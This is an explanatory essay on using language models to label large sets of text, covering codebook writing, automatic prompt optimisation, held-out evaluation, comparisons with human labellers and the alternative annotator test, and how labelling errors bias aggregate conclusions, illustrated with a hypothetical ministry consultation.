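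Examples may teach a model less than they seem to. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which wrong or random examples often worked about as well as correct ones. In those cases the examples probably conveyed the format of the answer more than the reasoning behind it. Also, if the model misreads the examples, the analysts have no written rule to correct.

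### A codebook as the prompt

A codebook is a written set of rules for labelling. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one for labelling what tutors do in online maths lessons. Each entry explains the label and gives clear examples, similar cases that don't qualify, borderline cases that do, and cases well outside it. They cite evidence from political science that giving a model entries like these, instead of only the label names, materially affects whether its labels measure the intended concept.

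Good codebooks take a long time to write. In one project that He and colleagues mention, literary scholars met every week for two semesters to agree on what counts as an act of God in a novel. In another, three experts spent three months on a codebook for Chinese policy documents, each labelling about 500 paragraphs a week and then comparing disagreements.

Experts who know their codebook well may still not know how to turn it into a prompt. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this. The software extracts the labels, definitions and examples from a document or spreadsheet, flags missing or duplicated entries, and writes a separate prompt for each of the codebook's questions about a text. The experts can read and edit these prompts and go back to earlier versions.

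Older models struggled with long instructions, so Smith, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models in the Loop*, had experts break their knowledge into short yes-or-no questions for the model. To find spam, an expert might ask the model whether a comment tells the reader to do something. A yes counts as a vote for spam, but a no counts for neither side, because plenty of spam makes no such request. A statistical model estimates how reliable each question is and combines the votes into labels for training a smaller model. On standard tests, this method made 19.5% fewer errors on average than asking the language model for the label directly.

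### Letting the model infer the rules

People can often label a case more easily than they can explain the label, and a model can help by proposing the explanation. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), the researchers gave a model five inputs with their correct outputs and asked it what instruction could have produced those outputs. An earlier method used the model's guess directly. Their program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), collects many guesses, tests each one on labelled examples and keeps the one that scores best. Across 24 language tasks, these instructions scored an average of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for human-written ones, with both averages taken over the middle half of the results.

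Most of those tasks had one simple rule, such as finding a word's second letter. A codebook has many, so Liu and Shi had a model explain each human label separately and then summarise the explanations as rules for each category. Experts checked the rules. If one was wrong, they added an instruction telling the model not to follow it.

The check matters because several rules can fit the same labels. Suppose every reply that the analysts labelled "company profits" is also angry. The model might produce a rule that applies the label to angry replies, and this rule would fit every example. An analyst who reads the rule will see the mistake immediately. If the analysts only put the examples in the prompt, the model might make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

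### Searching for better instructions

APE proposes instructions and selects one. Later methods repeat this, using the results of each round to write the next set of instructions. A careful version works like this:

1. Divide the labelled cases into three sets: one for finding mistakes, one for choosing between prompts and one for the final score.
2. Have the model label a batch from the first set with the current prompt, and collect the cases where it disagrees with the human labels.
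3. Give a model the prompt and these cases, and ask what in the prompt could have caused the mistakes.
4. Ask it for several new versions of the prompt that fix the problem.
5. Score each version on the second set and keep the best.
6. Go back to step 2, until the scores stop rising or the money runs out.
7. Score the winning prompt once on the third set.

Suppose an early draft of the ministry's codebook says: "Use 'cost to households' when a reply mentions a bill." The model gets two replies wrong:

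| Reply | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have to choose between water and heating." | Cost to households | None |
| "You have sent my bill to the wrong address twice." | Customer service | Cost to households |

When asked what went wrong, the model responds that the rule depends on the word "bill", while the analysts seem to care about whether people can afford their water. It then generates a proposed new rule: "Use 'cost to households' when a reply expresses worry about what people will pay for water, even if it does not mention a bill. Do not use it for mistakes in sending out bills."

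It also proposes a worse one: "Use 'cost to households' when a reply mentions a bill or heating, unless it mentions an address." Both revisions fix the two mistakes that prompted them, so those mistakes can't show which revision is better. On 200 replies from the second set, the original rule gets 150 right, the worse revision 151 and the better one 164.

Steps 2 to 4 come from Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. They called the written criticism a "gradient", after the calculation used to adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Their program kept the four best prompts after each round, so one bad revision couldn't ruin the search. The program raised F1 by an average of 15.3% over the starting prompts on four tasks, including detecting hate speech and sarcasm.

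*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that asks a model for a better instruction without first asking it to criticise the earlier ones. The prompt lists the earlier instructions with their scores, from worst to best, along with a few sample cases. On school maths problems, OPRO produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which brought one model's accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the familiar "Let's think step by step". An instruction like this can raise a score without containing any expert knowledge of the task.

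Many systems use several prompts, as the ministry's would if one prompt extracted complaints and another labelled them. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a toolkit for such systems. A developer describes what each step should receive and produce, and the software writes the prompts and finds useful examples by running the whole system.

A newer method, GEPA, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), changes how the search chooses prompts to revise. A prompt with a lower average score may still work on cases where every other prompt fails. For example, a model might label 80% of replies correctly with one prompt but miss every report of contaminated water, and label only 74% correctly with another but catch those reports. GEPA keeps both prompts and may combine their instructions. It can also use written explanations from the people who supplied the labels. GEPA beat the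 leading earlier optimiser in all its tests, which covered answering questions, maths and following instructions.

Scoring each promising prompt on the whole second set takes a lot of computation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) refines GEPA so that it needs 20 of these full checks instead of 30. The paper's versions, taken together, did better in seven of ten comparisons.

### Do these searches learn the experts' judgement?

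Melcer and colleagues tested whether the prompts get better because the model learns from its mistakes. They ran a search in which they told the model that wrong answers were right. On science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, the resulting prompts did not do significantly worse than those from a search with the correct answers. The researchers think most of the gains came from general advice, such as to reason in steps or keep the answer short. However, their tests of searches that also scored the candidate prompts were too small to rule out moderate harm from the wrong answers.

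Yuan and colleagues found the opposite on a task without correct answers. Two trained coders rated how intimate people's messages to AI companions were, and gave the same rating only 34.8% of the time. The researchers tuned a separate prompt to each coder's labels and tested both on 35 messages they had held back.

| | Match with coder A | Match with coder B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt tuned to coder A** | 75.2% | 41.0% |
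| **Prompt tuned to coder B** | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The sample is small, but the gaps are too large to come from general advice, which would have helped both prompts with both coders. The difference between the studies is probably due to the tasks, since a model can often solve a science question without help but can learn what a particular coder counts as intimate only from the labels.

A search can therefore copy one person's habits as readily as a shared standard. If one analyst labelled most of the ministry's replies about dividends, the final prompt may apply that analyst's view of dividends to all 50,000 replies. The analysts should settle their disagreements before the search starts, or tune a separate prompt for each analyst and see where the results differ.

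### Why the final score needs held-out labels

Suppose the analysts try 50 prompts on the same 100 replies, and every prompt would label 80% correctly in the long run. Some will score above 80% by luck and some below. If the prompts' mistakes are unrelated, the best score will probably be about 89%. The analysts would choose that prompt and report 89%, but it would label only about 80% of the remaining replies correctly. In practice, prompts share many mistakes, so the gap between the reported and actual accuracy would usually be smaller.

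Prompts can also fit the cases that shaped them too closely, like the rule about heating and addresses. Both problems are forms of overfitting. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was often 5 to 20% higher on the cases used for the search than on new ones. In most cases, the search still found better prompts than people had written, so overfitting inflated the measured accuracy more than it harmed the choice of prompt.

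*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends three stages, called explore, select and evaluate, and rules out reusing labels from the first two stages in the third. The ministry could split its 1,000 labelled replies into 300 for finding mistakes, 200 for choosing prompts and 500 for the final score. A score of 80% on those 500 replies would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

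This discipline matters more when searches are automated, because they can try so many prompts. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026) used an AI agent that made more than 50 attempts to improve a prompt based on a codebook. Within each version, the agent could use only one set of labels to make changes, and the researchers then tested the selected prompt on two other sets. Yuan and colleagues' software scores the final set once and checks whether any texts from that set appear word for word in the prompt.

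Analysts can easily break the rule by accident. If they see a disappointing final score and go back to editing the prompt, they have started using the third set to choose between prompts. They will need new labels for the next final score.

### Written policies for moderation and training

Companies that run websites have the same problem as the ministry, because they have to decide every day which posts break their rules. In August 2023, OpenAI described how it used GPT-4 for this work. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the written policy, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for an ambiguity in the policy, clarify the wording and repeat the process.

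Suppose a policy bans "instructions for theft" and GPT-4 flags a locksmith's lesson on opening a jammed door that the experts had allowed. Its stated reason might show that the policy never mentions intent, so the experts add a sentence about it. Or they may decide that their own label was wrong. OpenAI said that this process could cut the time it takes to change a policy from months to hours. The final labels could also be used to train a smaller, cheaper model. But experts who keep editing until GPT-4 agrees with them on a small set of examples risk overfitting too, and need fresh examples to test how well the policy works.

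A smaller model trained on labelled examples learns one policy, so changing a rule means retraining it. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss-safeguard that instead take a written policy as input each time they classify content, so a moderator can change the policy and apply it the same day. OpenAI acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better, and that the new models are slower and cost more to run.

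AI developers use written rules in the same way to train language models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles instead of labelling thousands of harmful answers. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles and learns from the improved versions. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in further training.

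In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis and colleagues worked backwards from pairs of answers for which people had already chosen a favourite. A model suggested principles that could explain the choices, and the researchers merged similar ones. They then tested whether a model that followed each principle would make the same choices, and kept the principles that worked best. The resulting list can expose a bias that no rater would have written down, such as a preference for longer answers. But different lists may predict the choices equally well, so a principle that fits is not necessarily the reason people chose as they did.

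### Using disagreement between models to find hard cases

All these methods need human labels, and experts have little time to supply them. He et al. looked for the cases where an expert's time would help most. They reasoned that if several models given the same codebook label a case differently, the codebook is probably unclear about that case.

They worked with a project in which two education researchers, both experienced maths teachers, labelled tutors' remarks in online lessons. The codebook had 29 labels, such as giving a hint or an example, and remarks that fitted none of them stayed unlabelled. The researchers took the codebook's first version, from January 2026, and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks, or "utterances", that the experts had never seen. They measured the disagreement on each one with normalised entropy:

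D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of models that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels that at least one model chose. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if every model chooses a different label. Suppose three models label a remark as giving a hint, two as prompting a correction and one as encouraging. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so:

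D = (0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431) / 2.585 ≈ 0.56

D would be 0.25 if the models split five to one and 0.39 if they split three to three. The even split scores lower than the example because the models chose only two labels. It can still reveal a serious gap in the codebook, so looking only at the highest scores would be a mistake.

The researchers also averaged D for each label, giving more weight to remarks for which more models had chosen that label. "Revoicing", or repeating a student's idea in other words, had the highest average, at 0.64. The label for telling a student that an answer is correct had the lowest, at 0.19. The researchers used this ranking to give the experts a mixture of difficult and easy labels.

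The experts then helped to revise the codebook in three ways:

- **Editing revisions.** A model rewrote the codebook entries based on the disagreements, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed its wording.
- **Answering questions.** A model looked for patterns in the disagreements and asked six questions about each selected label, such as how to tell it apart from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the remarks.
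- **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels. A model then rewrote the entries based on the labels and reasons.

The six models used each codebook to label 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled. The accuracy figures are averages over eight ways of combining the models' votes. For the first two methods, the table gives the best version.

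| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **First version** | | 53.4% |
| **Revised by a model alone** | None | 53.1% |
| **Experts edited revisions** | 53 minutes | 53.7% |
| **Experts answered questions** | 179 minutes | 60.5% |
| **Experts labelled with reasons** | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| **Revised by the experts over six months** | About 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

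Editing was probably the least useful because the model's draft resolved each disagreement by guesswork before the experts saw it. Experts can easily approve a plausible sentence that puts cases on the wrong side of a boundary. Labels with reasons showed which side was right and why, and they helped most with the labels that had caused the most disagreement, where F1 nearly doubled from 0.295 to 0.568.

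The experts found answering the questions the hardest work, rating the mental effort at 7 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for labelling. But they also gave the questions 7 out of 7 for bringing up distinctions they had not considered before. A team that is still deciding what its labels mean might learn more from such questions than from labelling.

The experts did these tasks after finishing the six-month project, so their reasons drew on what they had learned from thousands of remarks. They also did the labelling last, after practising on the other two tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that experienced people can pass on what they know quickly than that newcomers can acquire it quickly, and it does not show that three hours of work can replace six months. It also comes from only two experts on one project.

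Disagreement also misses some errors. If all six models misread the codebook in the same way, D is 0 and no expert sees the case. The ministry's analysts should therefore also send the experts some replies on which the models agree.

### What happens without reference labels

He and colleagues had first tried to improve the codebook without experts. They adapted two automatic search methods, including Pryzant and colleagues' "gradients", to learn from labels on which the models agreed instead of from expert labels, and they also had a model revise the codebook from the disagreements alone. All three new codebooks did worse than the starting one on a separate set of 586 remarks, scoring between 48.7% and 51.5%, compared with 55.0%.

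In another attempt, they had two copies of GPT-4o argue for the experts' opposing labels until the copies agreed. The copies reached the experts' final decision in 52.1% of cases. This fell to 47.6% when the researchers also gave each copy a profile based on its expert's doctoral thesis.

People, too, struggle to improve prompts without reference labels. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people who were used to working with language models wrote prompts for rating the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale. After each round, they looked at the model's labels and revised the prompt. They did this at least four times before labelling 50 tweets themselves. Only nine of the 20 had improved their prompts, as measured against those labels.

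The participants could see individual mistakes but had no overall score, so they couldn't tell whether a change that fixed the label on one tweet had made the labels on ten others wrong. Looking at 50 tweets per round instead of ten sometimes helped. The researchers also tried DSPy on the labels that participants had corrected along the way, but there were too few for it to work reliably. In a pilot with passages from scientific papers, one participant accepted nearly every label, possibly because the subject was too specialised for them to judge. Labelling even a small set of examples before writing a prompt would let people measure their progress.

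### When the standard changes during grading

People may change their minds about what they want as they see more cases, so labelling first does not guarantee a fixed standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. In their study, nine people who build products with language models graded a model's answers as good or bad. The model had to pick out well-known people and things from tweets, and the graders' standards were to become automatic tests.

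Some participants added a requirement when they found a kind of mistake they had not expected. Others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often answers did this, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. Another wondered whether "Nike" should count if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

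The participants may have changed the proper-noun rule because they realised that their first version was too strict for its purpose, or they may have lowered the standard to suit what the model could do. The ministry would want its analysts to improve a definition after reading difficult replies, but not to stop counting a theme because the model keeps missing it. To tell these two kinds of change apart, the analysts can write down the reason for each change and ask whether they would have made it if a person had written the labels.

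Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would make the standards settle completely, since new answers can always raise new questions. They compare this to the law, where court judges keep refining rules as cases arrive. Drift can also make old labels out of date. If the analysts decide halfway through that complaints about executive pay belong under "company profits", the replies they labelled earlier still follow the old rule. A search would treat some of those labels as evidence against the new rule, and a model that applied the new rule perfectly would lose marks in the final test. The analysts need to relabel the affected replies, including those in the held-out set, before using them in the search or the test.

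## How closely do models match human labels on new cases?

The ministry's analysts have kept back 500 labelled replies for a final test. In published studies, recent models usually match people on plain questions of topic. They do less well on concepts that experts have defined for a particular purpose, and their results vary widely on matters of taste and tone. These studies give some idea of what score to expect, but scores differ so much from task to task that the ministry still needs its own test.

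### Early comparisons with human labellers

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) cites the result as evidence that models beat crowdworkers in certain cases. Beating crowdworkers is a weak test for a government department, though, because its own analysts know the subject.

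In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's labels with human labels for 3,000 pairs of search queries and documents from TREC, the programme for testing search systems. Each human label came from the person who had written the query, and so knew what they were looking for. With the best of 32 prompts, GPT-4's kappa with these labels was 0.64. Other studies using documents from the same collection measured kappas of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowdworkers and 0.58 for people working in a laboratory.

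Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft also had feedback from Bing users who had marked the results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. Measured against this feedback, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowdworkers, and Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate. But the employees were guessing what a stranger wanted from a search, which is a different task from applying a codebook you helped to write.

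Social scientists got more mixed results. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from recent articles and found that its performance depended heavily on the dataset and type of task. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) tentatively reports that models seemed better suited to simple tasks than to ones that require cultural context.

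### Topics, expert concepts and matters of taste

The largest recent comparison is *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard. It uses more than 1,000 yes-or-no labelling tasks from about 300 public datasets, with up to 200 texts per task. Many questions were about facts or topics, such as whether an article is about sport or whether part of a legal filing is a judgment. GPT-5's median accuracy was 85%, compared with 64% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. GPT-5 did about equally well on datasets published before and after its training data ends, so it probably was not just recalling labels it had seen.

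The models did poorly on some tasks, which the median doesn't show. GPT-5 scored below 71% on a quarter of the tasks, and on the worst tenth the leading models could fall to around 50%, the score expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Expert concepts are harder. In He and colleagues' project on tutors' remarks, even the best codebook gave an accuracy of 65% across 29 labels. Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, found that a model's reliability can also differ between parts of one scoring guide. They studied requests that programmers had typed into ChatGPT, and scored each from 0 to 2 on three qualities:

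- context, meaning whether the request includes material such as code or error messages
- specificity, meaning whether it states the goal, the scope and any constraints
- verification, meaning whether it gives a way to check the answer

Two researchers scored 80 requests without seeing the model's scores, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve. ChatGPT (versions 5.1 and 5.2) scored the same requests using the same written definitions. The last two columns of the table show the model's total error across all 80 requests, calculated from the average errors in the paper.

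| | Weighted kappa | Points too low | Points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Context** | 0.53 | 37 | 1 |
| **Specificity** | 0.43 | 21 | 5 |
| **Verification** | 0.32 | 15 | 12 |

Context has the highest kappa but also the most errors, almost all in the same direction. The model needed more explicit evidence than the researchers did to give a high score, and a clearer rule might fix that. The errors on verification go in both directions, so no single correction would help. The researchers also disagreed with each other. Before they discussed their scores, the kappa between them ranged from −0.57 to 0.56, depending on the quality being scored and what had happened to the programmer's work. Some of these groups were very small, but it would be unfair to blame the model for all of the mismatch.

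High agreement can also mislead when labels are rare, as in the flood risk example. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), GPT-4o applied a codebook of 49 labels to 48 excerpts from a discussion among four medical students. It matched the human coders on 96% of 2,352 decisions, with an average kappa of 0.71. But GPT-4o applied a label only 151 times, and the coders disagreed with 57 of these. It also missed 28 of the 122 times the coders applied a label.

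On matters of taste, a model's low correlation with human ratings may still be as good as a person's. Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT-5 rate thousands of short texts for formality or politeness. Its ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.75 for formality and 0.52 for politeness, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. When they compared each person with the average of the other raters, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. GPT-5 was therefore worse than a typical person at judging formality but slightly better at judging politeness.

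### Why a model's labels differ from people's

A model may rely too much on the usual meaning of a label's name and too little on the codebook's definition. The medical students' codebook limited "excitement" to enthusiasm about possible new features or uses of a teaching tool, but GPT-4o applied the label more loosely than the coders did.

Asirvatham and colleagues found that a model can follow an unusual definition if it is short and explicit. They had GPT write 3,000 tweets and rate each from 0 to 100 on how "pro environment" it was. Without a definition, tweets about clean energy averaged 93, those about wildlife 85 and those about plants and landscapes 50. With a definition that counted only clean energy, the averages were 93, 6 and 5. The tweets were clear-cut and the definition was one sentence long, so a long codebook with borderline cases would be a harder test. The ministry's analysts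 could check whether the model is relying on the name "cost to households" by replacing it in the prompt with a neutral one, such as "theme 7", and seeing whether many labels change.

Small changes in wording can also alter the labels. Thomas and colleagues paraphrased parts of their best prompt in 42 ways without changing the task. GPT-4's kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and the researchers could not tell from reading the paraphrases which would do better. Asirvatham and colleagues, however, concluded that wording made little difference. They rewrote a rating prompt in 100 styles, including mock-Elizabethan English, and applied each version to 300 excerpts from US presidents' speeches. Average correlations with the original ratings were between 0.76 and 0.98, depending on what the model was rating.

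Part of this conflict comes from how agreement is measured. If a new wording lowers every rating by ten points, the correlation with the old ratings is still perfect. But if the ministry applies a label to every reply that scores 50 or more, replies that used to score between 50 and 59 will lose it. Asirvatham and colleagues' result is therefore more reassuring for a researcher who wants to rank speeches than for an analyst who needs a yes or a no.

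F1 is lower for rarer categories, even when the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose the model finds 80% of the replies that raise a theme and wrongly adds the theme to 10% of the others. If half of 1,000 replies raise the theme, the model adds it correctly to 400 replies and wrongly to 50, and F1 is 0.84. If only 50 replies raise it, the model adds it correctly to 40 and wrongly to 95, and F1 falls to 0.43, although accuracy rises from 85% to 89.5%.

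Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, found much the same pattern in 14 social science tasks. GPT-4's median accuracy was 0.88, but its median F1 was 0.59, because recall was 0.80 and precision only 0.51. BERT, a much smaller and older model that they trained on 1,000 human labels for each task, had better precision (0.71), worse recall (0.54) and a similar F1 (0.62). In the search study, relevant documents were also much rarer in the whole collection than in Thomas and colleagues' sample (fewer than 6% of labelled documents, compared with two thirds), so GPT-4's kappa of 0.64 might not hold across the collection.

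Some mismatches arise because the model is given less text than the human coders. One medical student described a simulated consultation that ended too early, and the student continued the story in a later excerpt. The coders labelled both excerpts, but GPT-4o labelled only the earlier one, probably because the software had it judge each excerpt separately.

Finally, new cases may differ from the ones used to develop the prompt. Thomas and colleagues split their documents in half at random 1,000 times and chose the best paraphrase on one half. In 989 of the splits, it also beat the original prompt on the other half. This is good evidence that a prompt chosen on some documents also works well on similar ones, but both halves came from the same collection. The medical study does not test even similar new cases, because the coders wrote the codebook from the same discussion that GPT-4o labelled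 and used quotations from it as examples.

Suppose the ministry's 500 test replies all arrived in the first fortnight, mostly from householders, and thousands of farmers then write in about irrigation. The final score would be weak evidence of how closely the model matches human labels on the farmers' replies. The analysts would need to label a fresh sample of those replies and score the model on it separately.

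### Is human agreement a fair yardstick?

A model's score means little on its own, so evaluators compare how well the model agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. This is fairer than demanding a perfect score, but it has weaknesses.

A model looks better when it is compared with weak labellers. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately choose careless or unqualified people for the comparison, and advise always reporting who the labellers were and how well they agreed.

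People can also share a mistake. If every analyst misreads a sarcastic reply as praise, a model that makes the same mistake agrees with them perfectly, while one that reads the reply correctly gets a lower score. Asirvatham and colleagues found a possible case of this when they tested how well a model and a human labeller could predict which arguments had won over readers on Reddit. The model was right 68.5% of the time and the human 60%. With only 150 cases, this difference is within the margin of error, but the test shows how an outside fact can settle a dispute that more human labels could not.

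Agreement with human labels works worst as a measure when people have good reasons to disagree. If two analysts call a reply rude and a third calls it blunt, the third may have been careless or may have a different, equally defensible idea of rudeness. An agreement score treats both cases the same. It also favours labellers that always take the most common view. Calderon and colleagues prove that on their own measure, the best possible labeller for categories always gives the majority's answer. A model can therefore score better than every person in the group by giving the majority's answer more often than any of them does.

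### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model may replace a human labeller. The model and at least three people label the same cases, usually 50 to 100. The evaluator then leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees more with the other people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each marked 100 replies as hostile or not hostile. Ana, Chloe and the model call one of these replies hostile, and Ben does not. To compare the model with Ben, the evaluator checks which of them agrees more with Ana and Chloe. Ana and Chloe both agree with the model, so the model is closer. To compare the model with Ana, the evaluator checks them against Ben and Chloe. Ana and the model both match Chloe but not Ben, so they tie.

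Over all 100 replies, the results might look like this:

| | Model closer | Tie | Analyst closer | Analyst's lead | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 1 | 87 | 12 | 0.11 | −1.16 |
| **Ben** | 8 | 80 | 12 | 0.04 | −2.46 |
| **Chloe** | 14 | 74 | 12 | −0.02 | −3.32 |

The analyst is closer on the same 12 replies in every row, because all three analysts agreed on those replies and the model did not. The model is closer when an analyst disagreed with the other two and the model agreed with them.

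A model is much cheaper than a person, so the test allows it to be slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance, ε, at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. The evaluator then calculates whether the analyst's lead is reliably smaller than the allowance:

t = (analyst's lead − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of replies. To get s, the evaluator scores each reply 1 if the analyst was closer, −1 if the model was closer and 0 for a tie, and takes the standard deviation of these scores. With an allowance of 0.15, t for Ana is (0.11 − 0.15) / (0.345 / 10) = −1.16. With 100 replies, t has to be below about −1.66 to meet the usual 5% standard, so the model succeeds against Ben and Chloe but not against Ana. The test also corrects for making several comparisons at once, which does not change the outcome here. The model passes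 because it succeeded against at least half of the analysts.

The model passes although Ana is clearly the better labeller. Without the allowance, it would not have succeeded against anyone, so the ministry should choose the allowance before seeing any results. The ministry should also read the 12 replies on which the model contradicted all three analysts, because those replies may have something in common.

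In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with six models, including GPT-4o, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. Success often depended on which feature the model was judging. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models they tried passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test requires the same people to label every case, which is impractical when a large team divides the work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this hundreds of times with different samples. The model passes if the results show that disagreement rises by no more than 10%.

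Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the best type of prompt for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The choice of prompt rarely changed the result, and the dataset mattered far more. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness. People's agreement on the loneliness labels was almost perfect, at 0.90 on a scale similar to kappa, but it fell to 0.61 at best when a model's label replaced one of theirs.

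One dataset of photographs came with known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks accurate labellers. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But a pass is weak evidence when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, even random labels sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which excludes most of their datasets of people's preferences between two AI outputs.

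### Whose judgement does a majority label represent?

In the invented example, the model agreed with Ana and Ben and not with Chloe on 14 replies, and the test counted all 14 in the model's favour. That is right if Chloe was careless. But she may have spent years answering calls from people in debt, and recognised desperation that Ana and Ben mistook for hostility. In that case, the model repeated their mistake and the test counted it in the model's favour.

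Larger groups have the same problem. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of labellers with different views, and found that a model that followed the small group rarely passed when the large one dominated. They then looked at real labels on whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the program drew labels from everyone. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B, the smallest of the four, passed. The other three failed among Latinx labellers, a difference that the overall results had not shown. A group may have too few labels to show that a model does well enough, so a failure does not prove that the model misjudges what the group thinks.

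For some labels, one person's answer should outweigh the majority's. The searcher knows what they were looking for, so their label should stand even if every crowdworker disagrees. Other labels, such as whether a reply mentions leaks, depend so little on the reader that a majority vote mostly removes careless mistakes. For a label such as "hostile", no one person's answer settles the question, so the ministry has to decide whose view it wants to extend to 50,000 replies. If it simply takes the majority label, it will extend the majority view of whichever analysts it happened to recruit. It could instead have people with relevant experience write the reference labels, or keep every analyst's label and report how often they split.

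## Can conclusions drawn from model labels be trusted?

A score such as F1 measures how well the model's labels match people's on individual replies. The minister, however, will read conclusions drawn from all 50,000 labels, such as that 30% of people worry about household costs or that farmers worry more than householders. Either conclusion can be badly wrong even if the model labels 90% of replies correctly.

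### Errors that do not cancel out

Suppose a smaller consultation draws 10,000 replies, and the model labels 3,000 of them, or 30%, as raising household cost. It is right about 9,000 replies, so its accuracy is 90% however the 1,000 errors are divided. If it wrongly added the label to 500 replies and missed it on another 500, the total is still right. But if it wrongly added the label to 800 and missed it on 200, the true total is 2,400, or 24%.

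Errors often go mostly in one direction like this. GPT-4, for example, added too many labels in Pangakis and Wolken's tasks. The examples in a prompt can also bias the labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a model that accepts or rejects answers, and found that the mix of labels in the prompt's examples could push scores up but not down. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though the study tested only one pair of models.

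Collecting more replies does not correct the error. The usual calculation on 10,000 labels gives a 95% confidence interval of 29.1% to 30.9%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true figure in 95% of repeated samples. With 100,000 replies the interval would be narrower but still centred on the wrong number.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues simulated a study with 90% accurate labels in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The study's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. The team also tested other researchers' suggestion that 70% accuracy may be enough for some totals. Flan-UL2, an older model, labelled a real set of texts about misinformation with 77.6% accuracy, but its estimate of the share that was misinformation was off by nine percentage points. The confidence intervals contained the true share in 0.6% of trials.

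Comparisons between two groups can be wrong even when the model is equally accurate for both. Suppose half of the 10,000 replies come from householders and half from farmers, and the model tends to mistake farmers' complaints about irrigation charges for worries about household cost.

| | Householders | Farmers |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise household cost, according to people** | 20% | 20% |
| **Label wrongly added** | 5% | 10% |
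| **Label wrongly missed** | 5% | 0% |
| **Model's accuracy** | 90% | 90% |
| **Raise household cost, according to the model** | 20% | 30% |

The ten-point gap comes entirely from the model's errors. With 5,000 replies in each group, it would still easily count as statistically significant, meaning that luck alone would rarely produce it. AI developers face the same problem when they use a model to grade two other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such comparisons are more fragile than a single score, because the grader may not make the same mistakes on both models.

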